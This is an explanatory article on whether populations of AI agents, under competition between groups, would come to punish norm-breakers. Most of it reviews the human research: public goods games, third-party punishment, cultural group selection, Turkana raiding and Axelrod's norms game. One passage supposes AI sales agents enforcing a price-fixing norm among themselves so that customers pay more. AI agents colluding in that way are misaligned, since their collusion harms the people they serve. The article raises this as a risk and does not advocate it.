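# Would competing groups of AI agents come to enforce norms?

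## Norms, punishment and the free-rider problem

Social norms are informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as waiting your turn, returning what you borrow and doing your share of the common work. Human groups maintain these rules partly because people disapprove of rule-breakers, avoid them or penalise them, often when they were not harmed themselves. One leading theory holds that this habit spread through cultural group selection, in which socially learned traits spread because groups that have them outlast or outgrow groups that lack them, or because other groups copy them. Companies and researchers now run AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own, in teams and in large populations. Whether those populations would also come to enforce norms, and for whose benefit, depends a good deal on the older question of why anyone punishes rule-breakers.

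A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, with disapproval or punishment for those who break it. Regular behaviour alone does not make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whatever they expected of their neighbours. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a norm because they prefer to conform, provided they believe both that others conform and that others think one ought to.

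A convention is a shared way of doing things that each person follows because the others do, with no punishment needed. When a phone call drops, it hardly matters which of the two people rings back, as long as they don't both ring or both wait. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in his book *Convention* (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share the idea that conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the outside world settles them. Norms need enforcing because people often gain by breaking them, whereas someone who departs from a convention usually loses by it. A group of programs that settles on one name for an object therefore has a convention, but this doesn't show whether any of them would accept a loss to hold another to a rule.

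There is some dispute about whether "rule" is the right word. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) objects that nobody has made clear what an unwritten, unspoken rule in the mind is. She prefers to define normativity by behaviour, namely complying, enforcing and commenting on what others do. Her definition suits programs well because an experimenter can observe all three behaviours without first deciding what goes on inside the program.

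A sanction is any penalty for breaking a norm, from a reprimand to a fine or exclusion. Second-party punishment comes from the victim, and third-party punishment comes from someone the breach did not harm. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) explain in *Third-party punishment and social norms* that outsiders matter so much because many breaches have no specific victim. A citizen who does not vote hurts nobody in particular, and a shirker in a large team harms each colleague only slightly. If only victims punished breaches, few norms would have anyone to enforce them.

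In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec what they would do if they witnessed various norm violations, such as a parent swearing at a daycare. Participants chose to do nothing in 73% of answers, gossip in 12%, make a derogatory remark in 10% and avoid the person in 5%. The scenes were imagined and the sample was almost entirely women, but the answers suggest that open punishment is uncommon. Participants also picked up metanorms, which are norms about enforcement. After seeing how others reacted to a different set of violations, they became more likely to choose whichever punishment they had seen most.

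### A public goods game in numbers

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. In the version that Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) used in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players hold 20 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes *c* points, in a group that contributes *C* points altogether, ends with

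20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*.

Each point in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 points to the group, but only 0.4 comes back to the person who gave it. A player who contributes all 20 points gets 8 back from that contribution and so loses 12, whatever the other three do. Each player ends with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. All four prefer the first outcome, but each does better individually by keeping the 20 points. A player who keeps them while the others contribute everything is a free-rider, and ends with 44 points while the others get 24 each.

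With a second stage added, players can spend points to punish each other. Each point spent removes 3 points from the target. The free-rider gained 12 points by not contributing, so one punisher has to spend 4 points to cancel the gain.

| What happens | Free-rider | Punisher | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| One keeps everything, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
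| One keeps everything, one contributor spends 4 points on punishment | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

(In the rows where all behave alike, the column headings only mark who is who.)

The punisher ends up with the least, 20 points, which is what everyone would have had if nobody had contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24 points. Each of them is a second-order free-rider, someone who obeys the norm but leaves the punishing to others. If the punishment works and the free-rider contributes next time, each of the other three earns 32 in that round instead of 24. The punisher therefore gains 8 points after spending 4, but the other two also gain 8 without spending anything. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes the general problem that providing punishment is itself a collective act, open to free-riding like any other.

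*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) explains that contributors who never punish do better than those who do, and so gradually displace them. Once punishers are scarce, ordinary free-riders return. Punishing contributors who don't punish only recreates the problem, because whoever does it takes on a burden that others can avoid.

Krasnow and colleagues also separate two things that punishment can do, and in the game these take different amounts of punishment. Punishment can get a free-rider to start contributing. For a player who compares keeping the points with contributing them, 4 points spent on punishment make the two equal, and anything more makes contributing the better choice. Punishment can also close the gap between free-riders and everyone else, which matters if people copy whoever is doing best. Here 4 points is far too little, since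 the free-rider still has 32 and the contributors have 24 or less. The punisher has to spend about 6.7 points to bring the free-rider down to 24, and 10 to bring the free-rider down to the punisher's own level, which leaves both with 14.

Real players punish free-riders anyway. Pfattheicher and Keller had 182 male students play six rounds of the game and told them that no two would meet twice, so nobody could expect to profit if a free-rider later contributed more. Three quarters still paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had.

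People who contribute nothing to a group may still punish others for contributing too little. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first measured how much each participant would give at every level of giving by the others. About 27% were free-riders, who would give nothing whatever the others gave, and 49% would give more as the others gave more. In a one-off game with punishment, 57% of the free-riders and 44% of the second group punished a player who had given less than they had. This comparison covers only 46 people and the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that free-riders punish more. But free-riders clearly do punish, which is hard to explain if punishing is an extension of generosity.

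### Punishment by people with nothing at stake

Punishment by victims is hard to interpret because victims have a grudge. Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments remove the grudge by letting a bystander punish. In the first one, 66 students in Zurich played once, anonymously, in groups of three. Player A held 100 points and could give up to 50 to player B, who had none. Player C, the bystander, held 50 points and could spend them on deduction points, each of which took 3 points from A. C stated in advance how much to deduct for every transfer that A might make. C gained nothing by deducting points, so a selfish C would never do it.

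Roughly 60% of the observers punished A at each transfer level below half. When A gave nothing, the observers spent 14 points on average to remove 42 from A. For every 10 points by which A fell short of an equal split, A lost about 8.4 to punishment, so A still came out slightly ahead by giving less.

Fehr and Fischbacher found a similar pattern for a norm of cooperation. Two players each held 10 points and could keep them or pass them to the other player, and the experimenter tripled any points passed. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a player who kept the points when the partner had passed theirs, but only 5 punished a player when both had kept them. Observers apparently judged keeping the points more leniently when the partner had done the same.

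Two further experiments, with 92 and 94 participants, compared how outsiders and victims punish. In the cooperation game, 67% of victims punished a player who kept the points, and so did 59% of outsiders when the offender's partner had cooperated. The two groups differed far more in how heavily they punished. Victims spent 8.4 points on average and removed about 25 from the offender, who had gained only 10 by cheating. Outsiders spent 3.1 and removed about 9, which left the offender with a small gain.

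Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that enforcement takes more than one outside punisher, and they add that real breaches probably often have several witnesses. That is plausible, but having several witnesses also makes second-order free-riding possible, because each can leave the punishing to someone else. In their experiments, each offender had only one possible punisher. The results establish that many people will pay to punish on a stranger's behalf, but the design could not measure how many would still pay if other witnesses were present.

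*Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) goes further, arguing that in many well-known experiments the punisher was also a victim, so revenge would explain the result. It adds that people spend very little on punishment when the design rules out revenge. The gap between 8.4 and 3.1 points fits this argument fairly well. Adults' willingness to punish unfairness toward others also varies widely between societies, a finding that prompted the study of 535 children in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment* (2025).

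Most of the evidence suggests that intervention by outsiders improves behaviour. *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pooled studies with 10,289 participants and found a medium-to-large positive effect, which was larger when the intervention was more severe or more likely.

Paying punishers, the obvious remedy for second-order free-riding, can backfire. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player could keep $20 or split it with another while a third looked on. Unpaid observers took money from 51% of those who kept it all and 8% of those who shared. A bonus of 5 cents per punishment raised these figures to 72% and 23%. Sharing fell, starting in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had experienced a penalty. Alam and Rai suggest that people no longer learn what the norm is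 from a fine when the punisher profits by it. If so, punishment works partly by communicating the norm, an effect missing from the 3-for-1 arithmetic of the public goods game.

### Two kinds of AI agent

Experiments on norms among AI agents use two kinds of program, and the cost of punishing acts on them in different ways.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as one point for each apple gathered in a simulated orchard. During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings after each batch of experience so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The behaviour normally stays fixed once training ends. Punishing loses such an agent 4 points of reward, so training will make punishment rarer unless something offsets the loss. The 8 points from a reformed free-rider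 could offset it, provided that the agents keep meeting and the algorithm links the later gain to the earlier punishment. The designer could also add a reward for punishing.

In a language-model agent, a program describes the situation to the model in text and turns the model's reply into an action. From one round to the next, usually only the text changes, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The text includes the instructions, a stored memory of earlier rounds, and a record of what the other agents did. A loss of 4 points is added to that record, but it doesn't automatically make the agent less likely to repeat the act that caused it. The agent might keep punishing at a loss for as long as the game runs, or never start, depending on the dispositions the model acquired in training and the wording of the prompt.

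An operator can still impose selection from outside by shutting down the agents that earn least and copying those that earn most. Relative earnings then matter, and the relevant prices in the game are 6.7 and 10 points instead of 4. The two kinds of agent also overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to train language models too. The distinction is mainly useful for finding the cause of a change in behaviour, which may lie in the rewards during training or in the text during use.

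### Three separate questions

Showing that AI agents would come to enforce norms requires evidence that they punish breaches at a loss to themselves, without being instructed to. The evidence is strongest when the breach did not harm the agents who punish it. If the agents in a group merely come to behave alike, that shows they have formed a convention, but not that they would enforce it.

Agents might punish norm violators even without competition between groups, either because punishing benefits them individually or because a language model has learned the habit from human writing. To attribute punishment to competition, an experimenter has to run the same agents with and without it and find that punishment spreads further with it.

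The norms a group enforces may not benefit its members or outsiders. Theoretical models show that punishment can sustain any group norm, cooperative or not. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment that tested this with human players in groups of four, using a game in which contributing was inefficient, and the title summarizes the result. Enforcement can also be parochial, favouring one's own group while harming outsiders. Sales agents that shut out any member who undercut an agreed price would be enforcing a cooperative norm among themselves, and their customers would pay higher prices.

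## The case that competition between groups spreads punishment

The theory of cultural group selection starts from the finding that punishment can sustain almost any norm. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson derived this result in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If they are right, groups that start out alike can end up with very different rules, some useful and some harmful, and each rule persists because members are worse off if they break it. In the theory, competition between groups then determines which rules spread.

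### How groups come to have different norms

In Boyd and Richerson's model, members of a group interact repeatedly and can punish a particular offender instead of withdrawing their own cooperation, which would hurt everyone. Sometimes one member gains more from everybody's cooperation than they lose by forcing all the others to cooperate. A few punishers then live alongside people who cooperate only under threat. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that second-order free-riding keeps this kind of punishment from rising above a modest frequency.

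Boyd and Richerson's more surprising result concerns moralistic strategies. A moralist obeys the norm and punishes both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Krasnow and colleagues object that punishing non-punishers only recreates the free-rider problem. But when almost everyone is already a moralist, hardly anyone needs punishing, so being willing to punish is a tiny burden, while a member who stops punishing becomes a target for the rest of the group.

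Suppose a group of four has a rule that each member must destroy 12 points every round, to nobody's benefit. As in the public goods game, each point spent on punishment removes 3 points from its target. A member who refuses saves 12 points but loses 18 if the other three each spend 2 points on punishment. A member who obeys but won't punish the refuser saves 2 points, then loses 12 when the two remaining punishers each spend 2 points on that member as well. Nobody gains by being the only one to disobey or the only one not to punish, and while everyone obeys, nobody has to spend points on punishment. The sums would be the same if the 12 points went to something useful.

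Which rule a group ends up enforcing therefore depends largely on its history, so groups can have different rules for competition to select among. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, illustrate this selection with two imaginary populations of herders. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm, while the other only forbids stealing from relatives. A single member of the second population wouldn't benefit from adopting the wider rule, because that would violate the local norm and the neighbours would go on stealing anyway. But the second population as a whole will tend to decline, as its members raise fewer children, move away or take up the practices of more successful people nearby.

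This step of the argument doesn't require self-sacrifice, because members of each population already do best by following the local rule. Each rule is stable within its own group, and competition only determines which one spreads. But moralists must keep track of who punished whom and who failed to punish a non-punisher, which is hard in a large group.

### Why punishing gets cheaper as it succeeds

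Boyd and Richerson returned to the problem with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). In their model, nobody punishes second-order free-riders, and competition between groups makes up for this.

Each group contains three types of people. Contributors pay a cost *c* to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. Free-riders pay nothing. Punishers contribute too, and then pay to penalise every free-rider in the group. Let *x* be the share of contributors, *y* the share of punishers and *d* the share of free-riders, so that the three add up to 1. The average payoffs are then

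contributor: *b*(*x* + *y*) − *c*

free-rider: *b*(*x* + *y*) − *p* × *y*

punisher: *b*(*x* + *y*) − *c* − *k* × *d*

Here *b* is what each member would receive if everyone contributed. The harm from being punished, *p* × *y*, rises with the number of punishers, and the punisher's own loss, *k* × *d*, rises with the number of free-riders.

All three types receive the same shared benefit, so only the remaining terms affect who does best within a group. Without punishment, a contributor does worse than a free-rider by *c*, whether free-riders are common or rare. With punishment, free-riders do worse than contributors who don't punish once *p* × *y* is greater than *c*. Punishers do worse than those contributors by *k* × *d*, but that gap closes as free-riders disappear. In their main simulations, Boyd and colleagues set both *c* and *k* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.8, which gives the following differences.

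| Share of free-riders in the group | Contributor's loss relative to a free-rider, without punishment | Punisher's loss relative to a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The loss from punishing never quite reaches zero, because people make mistakes. In the simulation, contributors and punishers failed to contribute 2% of the time, so there was always somebody to punish. Punishers would therefore slowly dwindle in an isolated group, unless competition between groups offset the drift. When free-riders are at 2%, the drift against punishers is fifty times weaker than the pressure against unpunished contributors, so much weaker competition between groups can offset it. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, give this as the reason some theorists expect selection between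 groups to favour punishment more easily than cooperation itself.

To see how much competition was needed, Boyd and colleagues simulated 128 groups and varied group size from 4 to 256 members. In every period, each individual met another and was more likely to copy that person's type if that person had earned more. About 1% of these meetings were with a member of another group. The groups were also paired at random, and each pair had a 1.5% chance of a contest in which the winner replaced the loser. The group with fewer free-riders was more likely to win. For example, a group with 10% free-riders would win 60% of contests against a group with 30%.

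Without punishment, cooperation stayed common only when groups were quite small. Small groups differ from one another by chance, whereas large groups tend to be alike, so competition between them does little to favor cooperation. With punishment, cooperation survived in much larger groups. It was more common when groups competed more often and less common when they mixed more. Boyd and colleagues also ran a version in which punishers lost a fixed amount however few free-riders there were, and punishment no longer helped cooperation. Its benefit therefore depended on punishers losing less as free-riders became rarer.

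The simulation assumes that groups with fewer free-riders win contests. That is reasonable for warfare, but it means the simulation can't show that cooperative groups really do win. It is also better at explaining how punishment survives than how it starts. With these numbers, punishers deter nobody until they make up a quarter of the group, and a lone punisher among free-riders has the worst payoff, so some other process must first make punishment common in at least one group. Chance could do this in a small group, and a tendency to copy the majority would then help to keep punishment common. In Henrich and Boyd's model, even a weak tendency of this kind can stabilise punishment, because the payoff disadvantage it has to outweigh is so small.

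The model also makes the simplifying assumption that all punishers contribute. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, which treats group selection as one of two distinct routes to altruistic punishment, makes the same assumption. But Weber, Weisel and Gächter found that more than half of the free-riders in their study punished others for giving too little. If such free-riders are common, punishment may be easier to start than the model implies, because they punish without also having to contribute.

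### How different groups have to be

A general formula gives the conditions under which a costly trait can spread through competition between groups. The geneticist George Price showed that selection on any trait can be divided into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them:

change in the trait's frequency = *β*<sub>g</sub> × *V*<sub>g</sub> + *β*<sub>w</sub> × *V*<sub>w</sub>

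*V*<sub>g</sub> is how much groups differ in the share of members who have the trait. *V*<sub>w</sub> is how much members of the same group differ in the trait. *β*<sub>g</sub> measures how much a group's average success rises as the trait becomes more common in it. *β*<sub>w</sub> measures how an individual with the trait does compared with others in the same group, and is negative if the trait lowers that individual's success.

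The trait spreads if the gain between groups outweighs the loss within them. Let *F* be the share of all variation that lies between groups, so that the ratio of *V*<sub>w</sub> to *V*<sub>g</sub> is (1 − *F*)/*F*. Writing *B* for the benefit to the group (*β*<sub>g</sub>) and *C* for the cost to the individual (*β*<sub>w</sub> without its minus sign), the condition becomes

*B*/*C* > (1 − *F*)/*F*.

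*F* ranges from 0, when groups are identical and no benefit is large enough, to 1, when all the differences are between groups and any benefit is enough.

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated *F* for neighbouring countries in *Culture Rather than Genes Provides Greater Scope* (2009). For culture they used answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs, and they compared the results with published genetic data. Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, works out the condition from their median figures. The benefit must be more than 14.15 times the cost for a cultural trait (*F* of about 0.066) and more than 311.5 times the cost for a genetic one (*F* of about 0.0032). So if a cultural trait leaves its bearer 1 point worse off than others in the group, the group's average must be over 14 points higher when everyone has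 the trait than when nobody does. That is demanding, but far more plausible than the 311 points a genetic trait would need.

Even the cultural figure is too low for group competition to spread plain generosity in the public goods game described earlier. Full contribution raises the group's average by 12 points, but a contributor ends 20 points behind a free-rider in the same group. The benefit is therefore only 0.6 times the cost, and *F* would have to exceed 0.625, which is more than any two neighbouring countries are likely to differ.

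Punishment changes this calculation. Suppose that being ready to punish keeps the whole group contributing fully, and that a punisher has to spend 4 points only once in a hundred rounds. The punisher then loses an average of 0.04 points per round while the group still gains 12, so the gain is 300 times the loss. That ratio easily passes the cultural threshold and just misses the genetic one. The estimate is rough because it credits punishers with the whole gain and leaves out the early rounds, when they would have had to punish far more often.

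Charles Darwin proposed that a tribe whose members stood ready to help one another "would be victorious over most other tribes". Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, call his argument plausible as far as it goes, but note that migration quickly erases genetic differences between groups unless very few people move. Culture varies more between groups than genes do, mainly because migrants can't change their genes but can learn the local language and customs. They often have to if the neighbours punish outsiders' habits, and their children then grow up with the local customs. Punishment therefore both enforces the norm and helps keep groups different enough for competition to act on them.

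Researchers still dispute how large genetic differences between groups were in the distant past. Bowles used a genetic *F* of 0.076 for ancestral hunter-gatherers, which would bring the required ratio down to about 12, slightly below the cultural figure. In a passage that Khan quotes, Bell and colleagues reply that data from living populations don't support a value that high, but they concede that modern nations may be a poor guide to the small populations of the last ice age. The same reservation applies to their cultural estimates, since nobody can survey the attitudes of people who lived 20,000 years ago.

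A more basic limit is that the threshold assumes fixed costs and benefits. Beheim and Bell point out in *Why cultural distance can promote* that the payoff from many social behaviours depends on how common they are. Jumping a queue provokes anger where few people do it, but may be the normal way to take turns where everyone does. They show that when payoffs work this way, greater differences between groups can help or hinder a trait that benefits the group. This applies to punishment, because its cost falls as it becomes common. The ratio of 14 is therefore a fair test for unconditional generosity but only a loose guide for enforcement, in groups of humans or of AI agents. Groups of AI agents might also differ from one another by much more or much less than nations do.

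### How one group's norms replace another's

Rebers and Koopmans distinguish three forms of cultural group selection. In differential growth, a group with useful norms has more children or founds more new groups than its neighbours. In selective copying, people adopt the practices of a neighbouring group that is visibly doing better. In direct conflict, groups fight over land or other resources and the winners displace the losers, as in the simulation by Boyd and colleagues.

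These processes run at very different speeds. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how quickly groups replace one another through conflict. Depending on the region, between about 2% and 31% of local groups disappeared in each generation. Often the members of a defeated group survived but scattered and joined other groups, which still ended their old group's culture. From these rates, they calculated that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

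The contest rate in the simulation fits this range. Each pair of groups has a 1.5% chance of a contest in every period, so a group faces an average 0.75% risk of destruction per period. If a period lasts about a year, as Boyd and colleagues interpreted it, the risk is roughly 17% over a 25-year generation.

The 500-year minimum also means that conflict can't explain a practice that spreads across a region in a few decades, though it may account for norms that lasted through much of human prehistory. Copying could be much faster, because neighbours can adopt a norm without waiting for a group to collapse. But people have to see that another group is doing better and guess correctly which of its many practices is responsible.

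According to Rebers and Koopmans, direct conflict is also the only one of the three mechanisms that predicts people will behave differently when a rival group is present. If past conflicts shaped human psychology, people should be more willing to punish free-riders during a contest between groups. Growth and copying give no reason to expect this, since they can favour a cooperative group that never meets a rival.

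Rebers and Koopmans tested the prediction online with 122 Dutch students in groups of six. Each student could keep €2 or put it into a group account, which gave €0.60 to every member. Afterwards, students could pay to reduce one another's earnings by 3 cents for every cent they spent. In the competitive version, two groups divided a bonus of €43.20 according to how much each had contributed. The researchers set the payoffs so that contributing cost a student €1.40 on balance with or without a rival group. They also ran two versions without a rival, one with high payoffs and one with low, in case people behave differently when more money is at stake.

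Students punished free-riders more when their group faced a rival. They did not punish contributors more, which suggests that competition hadn't just made them aggressive. Everyone played only once, so nobody could hope to benefit later from a free-rider's reform. However, the increase came entirely from a closer link between how much students punished and how much they expected others to punish. Rivalry apparently made them more willing to punish when they believed others would too, rather than more willing to punish alone. Past competition between groups might have produced this disposition, but the experiment can't establish where it came from, because no group in it replaced another.

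The theory also requires groups to pass on their habits of enforcement. In Baum and Richerson (2025), *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten undergraduates played a public goods game for ten rounds before a new group took their place. In one experiment, the outgoing group left written advice, which the experimenters read aloud to the newcomers. In another, some members stayed on. The effect of punishment depended on how many people joined in, so players had to coordinate, which they could do by sending messages. Over successive groups, coordinated punishment of free-riders developed. This supports the claim that newcomers can learn punishment as a tradition, but groups would also need to pass on their norms if those norms spread for reasons unrelated to competition.

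### Evidence from herders in Kenya

The best field evidence comes from northern Kenya, where herding peoples without a central authority compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. In *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Boyd studied a sample of 88 recent raids by the Turkana, an ethnic group that then numbered about half a million. Raiding parties typically included several hundred men, most of whom were neither relatives nor regular companions. Handley and Mathew report that in one Turkana area, raiding accounts for 20% of all male deaths and half of deaths among adult men.

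A warrior who hangs back lowers his own risk and may still get a share of the plunder, so each man has a strong reason to leave the fighting to others. Some warriors did desert or show cowardice, and their communities punished them. A coward's age mates may beat and fine him, and others may be less willing to help him when he needs it. Mathew and Boyd concluded that punishment at least partly sustains cooperation on this scale.

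Their study is evidence against the suspicion that costly punishment exists mainly in laboratories, and it shows that people can organise it without police or courts. It provides much less evidence about how the practice arose, because a study of one society can't show whether groups that punished cowards displaced groups that didn't. The age mates may also have been on the same raid and in more danger because of the coward, which would make them more like victims than like the disinterested observers in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments. And when a whole group shares the work of beating and fining one man, each punisher may sacrifice very little.

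Handley and Mathew looked for a pattern that past competition should have left in norms. If competition acts most strongly between groups that differ most in culture, norms should call for cooperation with culturally similar people and less concern for others. They surveyed 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about what people ought to do in matters such as raiding, crime, family life and sharing. Handley and Mathew used the answers to calculate *F* for pairs of clans and pairs of ethnic groups.

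Clans and territorial sections within an ethnic group differed little, with values from 0.002 to 0.058. Between ethnic groups, the values ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. Under the Price condition, a costly trait would need a benefit of at least 16 times its cost to spread through competition between clans, and nearly 500 times for the most similar pairs. Between ethnic groups, a benefit of 4 to 11 times the cost would be enough. If competition shaped these people's norms, it should therefore have produced more loyalty to the ethnic group than to the clan.

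The researchers measured cooperation by reading participants 16 short stories in which one person could help or harm a stranger, such as by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan of the same ethnic group, or a different ethnic group. For the Turkana, the stories also varied the stranger's territorial section. Participants judged whether the main character had acted rightly. An increase in *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that a participant would endorse cooperating, while geographic distance had no significant effect. Differences in raiding norms predicted the answers best, as one would expect if warfare caused most of the selection between groups.

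The statistics are less decisive than they look. Cultural difference and geographic distance were very strongly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms were less closely correlated with distance (0.63) and were still the strongest predictor. There were also few distinct values of *F* to compare, because nearly everyone who heard about a stranger from another ethnic group was assigned the same average value. Much of the result therefore amounts to people approving more of helping their own ethnic group, which many other theories could also explain. The participants also judged imaginary cases and gave up nothing themselves.

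Handley and Mathew argue that rival explanations fit the evidence less well. If people helped strangers because their instincts evolved among familiar neighbours, distance should affect whether they help, but the researchers found no sign that it did. If individuals promoted norms that benefited them, there should also be norms against raiding other ethnic groups, since herders know how many men the raids kill and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Instead, Turkana norms protect the livestock of nearly a million fellow Turkana and encourage raids on everyone else. Competition between ethnic groups would explain why the norms protect only fellow Turkana, though critics such as the anthropologist Daniel Smith doubt that this kind of evidence can distinguish selection between groups from other explanations.

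Of the four peoples, only the Rendille didn't fit the pattern. They endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, despite having more in common culturally with the other clan. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have arrived at the norm by deliberation. If so, at least one norm about whom to help arose because people worked out what would be good for them, and no less prudent group had to disappear first. The survey can't show how many of the other norms began this way. Handley and Mathew also took enforcement of the norms as given, so their survey tests whether competition shaped the content of norms, but not whether competition is also why people punish those who break them.

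## The case that individual advantage is enough

Punishing a rule-breaker can benefit the punisher. In the four-player public goods game, a player who spends 4 points reforming a free-rider gets 8 back. If people enforce norms for returns like this, enforcement can develop even in a group that has no rivals.

These returns shrink as groups grow. With 40 players and the same multiplier, a reformed free-rider's 20 points bring each player only 0.8 points per round, so the punisher needs five rounds to recover the 4 points. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that in large groups the direct gains from punishing are unlikely to exceed the punisher's losses. Supporters of the individual view have therefore looked for other ways punishing could benefit the punisher.

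### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players who repeatedly get a chance to break a rule, for instance by cheating in an exam. A player who breaks it gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each chance comes with a known probability, *S*, that any given player will see the breach. Players break the rule whenever *S* is lower than their boldness, which is the level of risk they accept. Their vengefulness is the probability that they punish a breach they have seen. A player who punishes loses 2 points, and the offender loses 9.

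Axelrod works through the score of one player, Lee. Lee gained 3 points by breaking the rule once and lost 9 when punished for it. Lee also lost 36 points to other players' breaches and another 18 by punishing nine of them, for a total of −60. Lee lost twice as much by punishing as by being punished, and gained nothing from punishing.

After each player had four chances to break the rule, those who had scored well above average left two copies of themselves and those well below average left none. The copies occasionally changed at random. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. At first boldness fell sharply, because many players were vengeful. Then vengefulness fell too, because punishing brought no return, and players could break the rule safely. Two runs ended with widespread rule-breaking, and only one kept even a partial norm.

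In a second version, the metanorms game, players could also punish anyone who saw a breach and did not punish it. Punishing a breach now protected a player from this second kind of punishment, and the norm became established in all five runs. The mechanism works the same way whatever the rule is, as with the moralists in Boyd and Richerson's model. One of Axelrod's examples is a lynching in Texas in 1930, where a bystander remarked that it was a shame and someone in the crowd broke several of his teeth with a bottle.

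The result depends on an assumption Axelrod called critical, that each player has a single level of vengefulness which applies equally to offenders and to people who let offenders off. He guessed that the two kinds of anger go together in real people, but had no evidence. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, let the two vary separately. When every player could observe every other, the willingness to punish non-punishers fell to zero, because doing so lowered a player's score and brought no benefit in return. Ordinary punishment could still survive in his model, but only because a single leftover enforcer had the power to punish the entire population for leniency.

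Axelrod's result also usually fails to hold in longer simulations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

It collapses because players so rarely break a well-enforced rule. A player who breaks it gains 4 points relative to each of the others, namely the 3 points earned and the 1 point that each of them loses. If all 19 others punish every breach they see, the offender expects to lose 171 × *S*, while each of the others expects to spend 2 × *S*. Breaking the rule therefore puts a player ahead only if

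4 > 169 × *S*,

which means that *S* must be below about 2.4%. The few remaining breaches are ones that hardly anybody sees, so hardly anybody sees a player ignore one either. A player who ignores a breach expects to lose 162 × *S* (18 possible punishers at 9 points each), whereas punishing it costs 2 points. When *S* is below about 1.2%, looking away is the cheaper choice. Lenient players then gain ground, and because they are also lenient towards one another, the pressure to punish weakens further. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance during long spells without any breach, when it makes no difference to anyone's score.

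Galan and Izquierdo could speed up the collapse by making random changes rarer or by using other plausible rules for who gets copied. Cutting the stakes of punishing non-punishers to a tenth also sped it up. They consider those lower stakes more realistic, since people may criticize a latecomer but seldom criticize colleagues who stay silent. Raising the gain from a breach from 3 points to 10 kept the norm in place in almost every run, because players broke the rule more often and lenient players were more likely to get caught tolerating a breach. Metanorms can therefore make punishing worthwhile, but in this model they do so reliably only when people keep breaking the rule and anger at offenders automatically extends to those who tolerate them.

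### Punishment as a signal

Axelrod also described a form of enforcement that demands less of the enforcer. People who refuse to deal with a known promise-breaker protect themselves and penalise the offender at the same time. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) apply similar reasoning to the punisher's own reputation.

In their model, a person called the Signaller can take a loss to punish someone else for being selfish. A Chooser sees this and decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning that cooperating with a partner is in their interest, and the rest will exploit whoever trusts them. The model assumes that trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing. For example, they stand to gain more from a grateful victim, and they usually have more partners to protect them from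 retaliation.

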